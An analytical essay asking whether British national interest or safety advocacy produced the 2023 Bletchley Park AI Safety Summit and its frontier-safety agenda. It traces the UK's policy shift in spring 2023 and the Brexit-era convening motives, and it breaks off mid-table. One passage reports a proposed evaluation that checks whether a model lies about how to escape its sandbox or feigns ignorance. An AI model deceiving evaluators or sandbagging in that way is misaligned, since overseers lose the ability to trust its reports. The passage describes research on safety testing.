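# Did British national interest produce the Bletchley Park AI summit?

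## What was the Bletchley summit, and how would British national interest explain it?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German ciphers during the Second World War. It took place about a year after the release of ChatGPT, which showed a wide public what recent AI systems could do, and some months after British AI policy had turned towards safety. Governments had already met about AI in the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but no earlier summit had been about the safety of the most capable systems. Observers disagree about why the British organisers gave most of the two days to severe risks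 from those systems and left bias, disinformation and lost jobs largely to other forums.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

The UK government planned for around 100 participants in its introductory guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). About 150 came, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The official attendee list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), has 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and trade bodies, and seven multilateral organisations. Half of the 40 companies and trade bodies had their headquarters in the United States (UKTN, *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and a Chinese delegation attended.

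The first day was for discussion across sectors. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), delegates split into eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse of AI in biological or cyber attacks, sudden jumps in capability, loss of human control, and the effects of advanced AI on society. The organisers grouped election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality under the last of these. The other four roundtables asked what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. A panel on AI in education closed the day.

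On the second day Sunak convened a much smaller group, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met separately with her foreign counterparts. Cuéllar (2023) recounts in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, sat in the closed final session with Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, company heads and a few civil society groups. Some of the civil society delegates felt shut out. One of them, Vidushi Marda, told TIME that most of the consequential decisions were opaque to her "even though we are in the room" (Perrigo 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*).

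### What the participants agreed

On the first day, the attending governments published a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Their commitments were modest and did not require any signatory to legislate. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in proportion to them, with each country acting according to its own circumstances and laws.

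The Declaration is also broader than the programme. In one paragraph, the signatories called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" issues. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Perrigo that the scope seemed to have widened late in the process to include nearer-term risks. The wider wording may have been needed to get so many signatures.

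Accounts differ on how many signed the Declaration. Its own list has 29 entries, one of which is the European Union, so the count is 28 countries, including Britain, plus the EU. The figure of 27 in press reports matches the number of foreign governments on the list of attendees, which leaves out the host. The attendee list includes New Zealand, which joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024, and lacks Chile, which is on the Declaration. Another list, in the UK government's statement on the *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), adds Mexico. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed that every nation represented had signed, which was wrong by one country if Mexico attended.

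A separate arrangement on testing had far fewer parties. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not on the list. (Cuéllar's article mistakenly says the deal included 28 governments, China among them.) The governments planned to build up their own capacity to test AI models, make sure outside evaluators examined new models before and after release, and share the results where they safely could. The companies agreed to support such testing of their next models.

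Sunak called this a landmark, saying that until then only the developers had tested their own products. But Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that the agreement was non-binding. The statement creates no duty to hand over a model or power to stop its release. Perrigo wrote that Sunak had already announced in June that three leading companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models, and that Sunak did not explain what the November agreement added.

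Britain contributed to the testing by turning an existing government unit, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI was the first government body of its kind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Harris announced an American institute the same week.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Sunak compared the plan to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next one in person, making Bletchley the first summit in a series.

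### Frontier AI and four kinds of agenda

The organisers called their subject "frontier AI". The government defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. The definition excludes a system that only reads X-rays, however good it is, although the government left room for a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 drops behind it as better ones appear.

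The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traced much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper by researchers from AI developers and policy organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The researchers defined a frontier model as one that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The British government instead defined the frontier by capability alone, and argued separately that two kinds of serious harm were most likely to arise there: misuse by people with bad intentions and loss of control over the systems.

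An agenda centred on such risks is a frontier-safety agenda. A host in 2023 could have chosen at least three others. The last column of the table shows what place each had at Bletchley, based on the programme, the Declaration and the Chair's Summary.

| Agenda | Main subject | What a host would hope to achieve | Place at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Severe risks from the most capable models | Safety tests, research, a shared view of the dangers | Three of the four roundtables on risk; the testing arrangement; the scientific report |
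| Growth and investment | AI as a source of business and better public services | Investment, computing capacity, faster adoption | The last of five official objectives; the education panel; an £80 million programme for AI in Africa |
| Ethics and present harms | Bias, loss of privacy, disinformation, lost jobs | Protection for citizens and workers | One roundtable; one paragraph of the Declaration |
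| Common rules or standards | Compatible laws, codes and technical standards | A treaty, a code of conduct or an agreed standard | Discussion, with the stronger proposals put off to later summits |

The types overlap in practice. Participants at Bletchley agreed, for example, that the world needed common safety standards, and some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved otherwise. Both ideas belong to rule-making as much as to frontier safety. Ministers also made more than one type of argument. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing the opportunities of AI, which is a growth argument. It is therefore better to classify a summit by how the host allotted the time and what the participants agreed to do than by its speeches, and both of these make Bletchley a frontier-safety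 summit.

Each of the alternatives had support at the time. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society organisations called the meeting a "missed opportunity", partly because it prioritised speculative future risks over harms already under way. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 had just agreed a code of conduct for developers. The government answered that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to address bias, misinformation and automation, and that its summit should not duplicate them. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records British officials giving the same reason for the summit's narrow scope.

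### The national-interest explanation and its rival

On the national-interest explanation, Britain's diplomatic, economic and political motives suffice to account for the summit, agenda included. There are four of them:

- After leaving the European Union, Britain wanted to show that it could still bring other states together on a subject of its choosing.
- It wanted AI companies, and the investment and skilled staff that follow them, to settle in London.
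- Sunak wanted an achievement that people would remember him for.
- Britain wanted a useful place between Washington and Beijing, as a country where the two could meet.

Contemporary commentators found all four plausible. Hardman wrote in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* that, for Sunak, leading the conversation on AI was partly about the country's identity after Brexit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government inferred from the effort behind the event that he was "a PM with one eye on his legacy". The New Statesman thought Britain was starting to sound like the next Geneva or Reykjavik, a venue for bigger powers. Chris Smyth of The Times, quoted in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, counted three aims behind the summit and judged that only one had much to do with AI.

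These are outsiders' readings of motive, and commentators who look for self-interest in a prime minister will usually find some. But ministers used similar language themselves. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* states that the plan for the institute was meant to "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety". This motive isn't discreditable, since governments rarely pay for summits purely out of benevolence and can be right about the danger while acting in their own interest.

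The four motives could explain why Britain held a summit, but they do little to explain its agenda without the niche argument or something like it. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* credits Britain, as host, with "considerable license" to shape an agenda that fitted its national goals. The niche argument is that other bodies had already taken up ethics, general principles and codes of conduct, so a country looking for a subject of its own would have had reason to pick frontier safety because it was still unclaimed.

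The rival explanation is safety influence, meaning pressure on the government to attend to severe AI risks, through arguments, proposals and people from AI companies or independent groups. The July paper on frontier AI is one piece of evidence for it. Another comes from Cuéllar, who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He said Carnegie's staff worked with the British government behind the scenes, made the case for an international panel of experts and for testing before release, and helped to sketch an AI institute. But he is an interested party, and his account concerns the summit's outcomes more than the original choice of subject. Kak gave a hostile version of the same explanation when she told Perrigo that industry had completely captured the conversation.

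The guest list is limited evidence of who influenced the government. It included groups that worked on catastrophic risk, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, but also the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are better known for work on present harms. An invitation in October also cannot show who had persuaded the government months earlier.

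### Why a summit, why in Britain, and why on frontier safety?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: why the government held a summit at all, why Britain hosted it when other countries could have, and why its subject was frontier safety. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Suppose a woman moves to a new street and wants her neighbours to think well of her. She invites them to supper at her house, because she has the largest table, and serves fish. Her wish to be liked explains why she gave the supper, and the table explains why she held it at her house, but neither explains why she served fish, since a pie would have pleased the neighbours just as well. She may have chosen fish because the family opposite had served pie the week before, or because a friend in the fish trade had been talking to her for months. Her wish to be liked rules out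 some dishes, such as any her guests would refuse to eat, but leaves many others possible.

The family opposite corresponds to the niche argument, and the friend to safety influence. A wish for standing after Brexit can explain why Britain called a summit, and may exclude subjects on which nobody would have come, but it could also have led to a summit on investment or technical standards. To show that this motive accounts for the agenda, one has to give a reason to think that the government, with the same motive but without the safety influence, would still have chosen frontier safety.

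The government's public case for hosting mostly explained why the summit should be in Britain. In a release of 24 August 2023, which Bletchley Park posted on its website, ministers cited Turing's legacy, the British origins of DeepMind, more than 50,000 jobs in AI and a contribution of £3.7 billion to the economy. These would have been equally good reasons to hold an investment summit there. Ministers also made one argument specific to safety, claiming that Britain had invested more in AI safety research than any other nation and citing the initial £100 million behind the Taskforce. That investment would give Britain a reason to host a safety summit, but it doesn't explain why the government committed the money in the spring of 2023.

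## What changed in British AI policy between March and June 2023?

Between March and June 2023, the focus of British AI policy shifted from growth towards safety. At the end of March the government treated AI mainly as a source of growth and gave existential risk one sentence. In April ministers announced £100 million, chiefly to help Britain build and adopt AI. They directed the money towards safety research only in June, and later cited it as an investment in AI safety. Ten weeks after the end of March, the government was inviting other countries to a summit on AI safety. A country's diplomatic and economic interests rarely change in ten weeks, which is a reason to think that something else changed the policy.

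### The March white paper

On 29 March, ministers presented Parliament with a white paper (a formal statement of policy), the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The government planned no new legislation at first. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as fairness and accountability, to the uses of AI in their own sectors. In her foreword, Donelan wrote that Britain, having left the European Union, was free to become an "AI superpower", and warned that heavy-handed rules could slow AI adoption.

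Severe risks come up in a box about a proposed central function for assessing risk across the economy. Officials would use it to monitor, among other things, "high impact but low probability" risks. Ministers gave as examples existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most kinds of mental work that people do) and risks to biosecurity. They immediately added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. This short passage shows that officials knew the argument about extinction before the warnings of April and May, and thought monitoring was a sufficient response.

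Ministers also wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, gave Britain "a clear opportunity" to lead the global conversation on how to regulate them. They wanted flexible regulation that businesses would like. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that they thought it premature to take specific regulatory action on these models, because it might stifle innovation. So in March ministers already wanted Britain to lead, but they had not tied that aim to a frontier-safety agenda.

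### The Taskforce in April

The government had first announced the Taskforce in March, as part of the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security policy. On 24 April it committed the initial £100 million and explained the purpose in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The Taskforce would build "sovereign" capabilities, by which ministers seem to have meant a national capacity to develop and use foundation models. It would also spread the use of these models across the economy. It would spend the money on infrastructure for the models and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth.

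In the same release, ministers said they wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan said the Taskforce would prioritise the models' safety and reliability, because the public and businesses would otherwise not trust the technology enough to adopt it. This is a sensible aim, but it is quite different from asking whether an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developers could lose control of it.

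Pieters (2023) posted *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where the risk of extinction from AI is a common subject. He might have welcomed a turn to severe risks but did not see one, and he thought the primary motive appeared to be economic growth.

### Warnings from scientists and companies

Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities, strict certification and rules on liability for harm caused by AI. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, they included the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth and the director of a Cambridge centre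 on existential risk. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, soon referred to the letter in a parliamentary debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe.

In April, Hogarth published a widely read article in the Financial Times. He warned that the race to build "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and he urged people in government to question the heads of AI companies under oath. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

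Researchers had been making arguments similar to these four warnings for a decade. Now the arguments also came from people building the systems, whom a minister could ignore less easily than a philosopher, and more people heard them. The warnings contained little new evidence about the technology, and none rested on a recent accident or experiment.

### The May meeting and the June announcements

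Six days before the statement on extinction appeared, Sunak met the same three chief executives (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) in Downing Street. According to their joint account, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", which the white paper had covered in a box eight weeks earlier. Sunak said that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion, but the account does not mention a summit. The executives agreed to work with the Taskforce, whose tasks, as described there, included better public services and "approaches to AI safety".

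The government announced a global AI summit two weeks later, to coincide with Sunak's visit to President Biden at the White House on 8 June. According to its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, participants would agree measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI". Near the top of the release, which Business News Wales reprinted as *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ministers recalled the experts' warning of the week before, evidently because they wanted readers to see the summit as a response to it. A Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), listed "frontier systems" among the subjects, but the government did not limit the summit to them until September.

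On 12 June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The national ambition of March remained, but it now focused on safety.

Six days later the government appointed Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. In the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said safety research in the run-up to the summit would be a key focus in the coming months. They still wrote of growth and seizing opportunities, but no longer mentioned the pilots or procurement. The budget was still £100 million. When ministers told Parliament the Taskforce's new name in September, they still described the original purpose of the money as helping Britain adopt safe AI.

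The government redirected the money to safety research at about the time it decided to hold the summit, which weakens the claim that record spending on AI safety qualified Britain to host it.

### Who first proposed a summit?

In 2018, a House of Lords committee suggested a global AI summit in London, so the idea was not new in 2023, but it still matters who revived it. If the heads of three AI companies proposed the summit to Sunak, the companies influenced it from the start. If the proposal was Sunak's, they may only have gone along with a plan that suited him.

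*From Turing to Tomorrow* gives the first version, in which the three executives met Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. It relies on a 2024 Politico article by Vincent Manancourt, so it is a second-hand source on this point. The history comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had worked on the July paper about frontier models. GovAI is therefore not a neutral observer of how the idea of frontier safety reached the government, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what the companies did.

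Perrigo gives nearly the opposite version in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit Britain was already planning for November.

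The dates do not quite fit, because the meeting was on 24 May and the declaration came out on 30 May. Sunak may have seen the text early, or the two people may have merged the meeting with something he said later. The mention of November may also be hindsight, because the government gave no date when it announced the summit in June. If the two people misremembered these details, they could also have misremembered whether the summit was already planned.

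Clifford, who became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave evidence to MPs the week after it took place. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that the prime minister decided to hold the summit "in the summer", and he attributed the decision to the state of the technology. He called the moment "the calm before the storm". He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that in 2024 developers would release models with 10 to 100 times that investment. Even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

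This is the fullest insider account of why the subject was safety, and the reason he gives is real. But he was speaking as the prime minister's envoy, two days before his appointment ended, so he would naturally credit Sunak with the idea. "In the summer" is also too vague to show whether the decision came before or after the meeting of 24 May. The joint statement has a similar weakness, because its wording had to suit both the prime minister and the companies. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, called the summit Sunak's "brainchild", which is probably a journalist's shorthand.

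Nobody can say with confidence from this evidence who first suggested a summit. Both accounts could be true if Sunak's staff were already considering one when the executives encouraged him to hold it, and that seems at least as likely as the idea having come from only one side. Knowing who suggested it first also wouldn't show where the agenda came from, because a summit on "AI governance", which the executives supposedly suggested, could have been about technical standards or present harms.

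### Outsiders in government

It is easier to trace the people involved than the origin of the idea of a summit. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people who want to start technology companies, and chaired the government's agency for high-risk research. A profile in TIME describes him as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms and says he helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023. The April press release names him as the adviser on its development until it had a chair. He was therefore close to the government's plans before the meeting in May and had contacts in both the government and the AI firms.

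In March, Hogarth signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. In April he told governments in the Financial Times to slow the race down, and in June he took charge of a £100 million government unit that reported directly to the prime minister. He was also an investor whose past holdings included Anthropic. The terms of his appointment required him to divest from companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. This dealt with his financial interest but not his opinions, which were presumably part of the reason ministers chose him.

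In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, published in July, Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested tests that the Taskforce could run. One would check for deception by asking a model how someone could break out of the closed environment in which it runs, and seeing whether it answers honestly or pretends to know less than it does. Clark conceded that the example might turn out to be wrong. At the same time, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent think tank in London, sent evidence to the technology department, DSIT. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR welcomed the white paper but pointed to heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" since March. CLTR had also worked on the July paper about frontier models, which it presented to the prime minister's AI advisers in Downing Street.

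Laurie Clarke of Politico connected many of these people to effective altruism in *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Effective altruism is a movement with roots in Oxford whose members look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think preventing extinction from AI is one of those ways. Clarke found that donors from the movement had funded three of the four organisations that partnered with the Taskforce that September. One of the Taskforce's first two researchers held a $1 million grant from the movement's largest funder, and one of his doctoral students had been advising the technology department since April. Clifford had told a conference of effective altruists in June that they should consider joining the government.

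The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites this reporting in arguing that existential fears became prominent in 2023 and often drew attention away from the material harms of corporate control over AI. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, which itself works on AI safety, told Clarke that the movement had grown subservient to the AI companies and spoke of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. The movement's largest funder denied this and said that many of its grantees supported strong regulation that the industry opposed. A government spokesperson disputed that the movement had influenced policy and said Clifford was not part of its core.

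Clarke gives good evidence of who was present but weaker evidence of what difference they made. Most of the links date from the months after the June announcement, when the government was hiring people to carry out a policy it had already adopted, and a safety unit would be expected to hire people interested in safety. Only the few links that existed by April or May, chiefly Clifford's role and the companies' access to Sunak, could help explain the change itself.

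Some evidence also suggests that the companies did not simply dictate policy. Perrigo reports that after the June announcement British negotiators asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the developers' most valuable property. The companies considered this a nonstarter. The government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that it had been a mistake. A government that the companies controlled would be unlikely to have asked, though the outcome does show that the companies had more bargaining power.

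### The argument from timing

The argument for an outside cause is that policy changed between March and June 2023 while all four national-interest motives stayed much the same. Over those ten weeks the government went from light regulation and adoption to a safety summit and a safety research unit. Unchanged motives cannot by themselves explain that shift, so on this argument something else must have moved the agenda. The letters, the articles and the meeting all date from the weeks when policy changed.

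The agenda may have moved less than this suggests. Ministers had already named existential risk in the white paper and promised leadership on safety in April. The white paper also developed proposals from July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so if much of its text reflected older thinking, officials may have changed their minds earlier than the documents imply. I give this argument limited weight, though, because the government wrote the April release five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the money was still for procurement and pilots.

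A more serious reply is that fixed interests can call for new behaviour when circumstances change. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and its success may have given Britain a new reason to lead on AI safety. Britain may also have needed a role more urgently. In May the New Statesman reported that the country was falling behind the United States and the EU on AI rules, and that the White House had rebuffed British overtures for a joint technology council. On this view, the government acted because it saw an opportunity, and nobody had to persuade it.

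Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk who calls himself an effective altruist, offered Clarke a related explanation. He said groups like his had been petitioning the government for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse." Belfield has some interest in playing down his movement's power when journalists are writing about capture, but his point is a good one. If years of steady lobbying had achieved little, it cannot explain the policy change in spring 2023 any better than steady national interests can.

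ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out before the white paper, and ministers discussed such models in it at some length without concluding that they needed a safety summit. The main change between the end of March and the start of June was that well-known people said alarming things about AI in public, and some of them said the same to the prime minister. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, and attributes this to both the statement on extinction and the rise of chatbots.

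Even if the government acted from self-interest throughout, the people who raised the alarm about AI helped create the opportunity it saw. Their warnings could influence ministers by changing what they believed about the danger or what they stood to gain from being seen to deal with it, and the documents of 2023 don't allow us to separate the two effects. The documents also don't show whether the companies or the independent advocates mattered more, since both signed the statement of 30 May and both had access to Downing Street by July.

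The April announcement is probably the closest example we have of British policy made after ChatGPT appeared but before the government took the warnings about AI seriously. The example is imperfect, because the pause letter was already out and Clifford was already involved. The government already wanted to lead the world on AI safety in April, and proposed to do so by buying reliable AI for public services.

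## Did the wish to convene after Brexit call for a safety agenda?

British governments had wanted to lead an international discussion of AI for at least five years before Bletchley, but until 2023 they wanted it to be about ethics, democratic values, common rules or trade. The wish to convene other states therefore does not by itself explain why they chose frontier safety in 2023. The usual explanation is the niche argument that other bodies had taken up the older subjects in the meantime. This explains fairly well why the government narrowed its summit to frontier AI in September 2023, but much less well why ministers had made safety the subject in June.

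### A London summit on ethical AI

The closest precedent for Bletchley is a proposal from April 2018, when the House of Lords committee report *AI in the UK* recommended that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would attend "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI.

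The peers' reasoning was an early version of the niche argument. They thought Britain could not match American or Chinese investment and called vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI unrealistic and unhelpful, so they wanted a role that a smaller country could fill. They believed democracies needed shared ethical principles for AI, which neither America nor China was likely to supply. The Trump administration seemed uninterested in AI and wary of international leadership, a few companies dominated the American industry, and China showed few signs of limiting intrusive uses of AI by the state. Britain could offer computer scientists, humanities departments, law firms, the BBC and long experience of diplomacy. Matt Hancock, then a minister, had told the committee that there were "gaps across the world that no one has yet filled".

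Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, had also warned the peers of an arms race in which countries might disregard safety. The peers concluded that Britain should steer AI in a more co-operative direction, but they still chose ethics as the subject of the summit. In 2018, then, the peers looked for a gap that suited British strengths and arrived at an agenda that the organisers of Bletchley later left mostly to others.

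Ministers did not take up the idea. In its reply of June 2018, the UK government pointed to three new domestic bodies, which would together show "global leadership on AI", and to a deal with industry worth up to £950 million. It did not mention a summit. Britain was due to leave the EU nine months later, so if the wish to convene had been enough to produce an AI summit, this would have been a good time for one. Ministers may have thought AI too minor a subject to bring governments to London, or they may have been busy with Brexit.

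### What Britain asked of other countries before 2023

Theresa May had already raised the subject that January at the World Economic Forum. In *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (May, 2018), she called for shared rules that would, for example, stop algorithms from perpetuating their developers' biases. She offered Britain's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a partner for other countries. But she spent more of the speech on the economic benefits of AI, and wanted Britain to be the place where AI companies set up.

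In the same speech, May recalled a meeting she had convened at the United Nations the previous September with the French and Italian leaders, where governments and technology companies discussed how to remove terrorist content from the internet faster. Like Bletchley, the meeting addressed a narrow security subject and needed technology companies to attend. This is modest evidence for the national-interest explanation, because it shows that a British prime minister could choose such a subject without pressure from people worried about advanced AI.

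Boris Johnson made a more ambitious proposal four months before Britain left the EU. Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, invited the assembled countries to a summit in London the following year to work towards "a common set of global principles" for emerging technology. He wanted designers to build in freedom, openness and pluralism from the start. He warned of constant surveillance, automatic censorship, and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage or an operation. He mentioned machines that might wipe out humanity, but as a joke about "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future".

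UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, interpreted the speech as an attempt to show that Britain was still valuable in the world as an initiator of important projects. It also saw the speech as a continuation of May's "ethical AI". Johnson's invitation is probably the purest example of the wish to convene before 2023, and it would have led an observer to expect a summit on ethics and common rules.

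Britain held an international technology meeting in London in November 2021, although it is unclear how much this owed to Johnson's invitation. According to the UK government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, the meeting fulfilled a commitment made under Britain's G7 presidency and had 200 participants, some of them online. Over 20 "like-minded democratic countries" took part (UK government, *Future Tech Forum*, 2021). They discussed climate change, health, access to data and an open internet. Euronews (2021) reported that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, told delegates that Britain would go further than any other country in regulating social media. The forum covered both the benefits of technology and the harms that people were already suffering online.

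Two months earlier, ministers had published a ten-year plan for AI, the UK government's *National AI Strategy*. In the press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, they said they wanted Britain to be a global leader in AI governance. The strategy included some rule-making but was mainly about growth, and its international measures mostly concerned trade and research. Ministers planned to put AI provisions into trade agreements, carry out a declaration on joint research with the United States, and use foreign aid to support AI in developing countries.

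In the 2021 strategy, the government also said it took the long-term risk from "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. Ministers asked officials to coordinate an assessment of it across government. They therefore knew about the risk and wanted to lead other countries on AI, but for the next year and a half they did not connect the two.

GPT-4 did not exist in 2019, and a summit that year on the dangers of the most capable models would have puzzled most guests. The fact that nobody proposed one is therefore weak evidence that the wish to convene could not lead to a frontier safety agenda. It is better evidence that other agendas satisfied that wish equally well, since May, Johnson and the peers all wanted Britain to lead but had different subjects in mind.

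### What Britain lost by leaving the EU

Leaving the EU gave Britain a stronger reason to convene other countries, because it lost its say over EU rules that foreign technology companies often follow. Companies follow these rules to reach the EU's many consumers, and may then apply them elsewhere because one product is cheaper to run than two. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect. As a member, Britain had votes and officials in the institutions that wrote the rules. It can now write its own, but its market is much smaller, so a company that dislikes British rules gives up less by staying away.

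A few days before the summit, Chatham House asked in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) whether Britain could hope for a "London effect". It compared this with the Brussels effect and with a "Beijing effect", in which China sells cheap digital infrastructure to other countries, arguably tying them to its own surveillance and data practices. Britain had neither the EU's market nor China's infrastructure, and Chatham House thought a London effect would at first have to rely largely on convening power and setting an example.

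Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He was sympathetic to the summit and thought it self-evident that hosting it was in Britain's interest. He added that few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected the world to let Britain take the lead on AI in 2023.

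The wish to convene after Brexit points to a summit on common rules or standards. Britain had lost influence over rules, and the obvious remedy was to seek it by other means, which is roughly what Johnson proposed. In 2023, however, the government was badly placed to hold such a summit. Ministers had planned no new legislation in their March white paper. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Sunak told an audience the week before the summit that countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate", and that his AI minister said no AI bill was planned for the next session of Parliament. The EU, meanwhile, expected to have a law by the end of the year. Britain would have had no rules of its own to offer, and its guests would have measured every proposal against the EU's planned law.

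So Britain's situation after Brexit favoured subjects on which a meeting could succeed without anyone passing a law. Frontier safety qualified, at least in the form it took at Bletchley, with voluntary tests and a scientific report. Investment or scientific research would have qualified too.

### The niche argument at its strongest

Many organisations took up AI ethics soon after the peers proposed it as a subject. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, surveyed the field in June 2019, six months before the date the peers had set for their summit. By then the OECD had published principles for AI, which its 36 members and six other countries endorsed, and G20 ministers had agreed their own version. UNESCO was considering an instrument on AI ethics, and the Council of Europe, data protection authorities, engineers and companies all had their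 own projects. The Trump administration, which the peers had thought unlikely to take much interest, also endorsed the OECD's principles.

By mid-2023 the field was even more crowded. The table lists the main work then under way and each body's type of agenda.

| Body | Work on AI in 2023 | Type of agenda |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A binding law, expected by the end of the year | Common rules |
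| Council of Europe | A treaty on AI and human rights, under negotiation | Ethics and present harms; common rules |
| OECD and G20 | Principles agreed in 2019, and work on applying them | Ethics and present harms |
| United Nations | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, adopted in 2021 | Ethics and present harms |
| G7 | The Hiroshima AI Process, begun in May, which produced a code of conduct for developers in October | Common rules, with some frontier safety |
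| United States | Voluntary commitments by seven companies in July; an executive order in October | Common rules, with some frontier safety |

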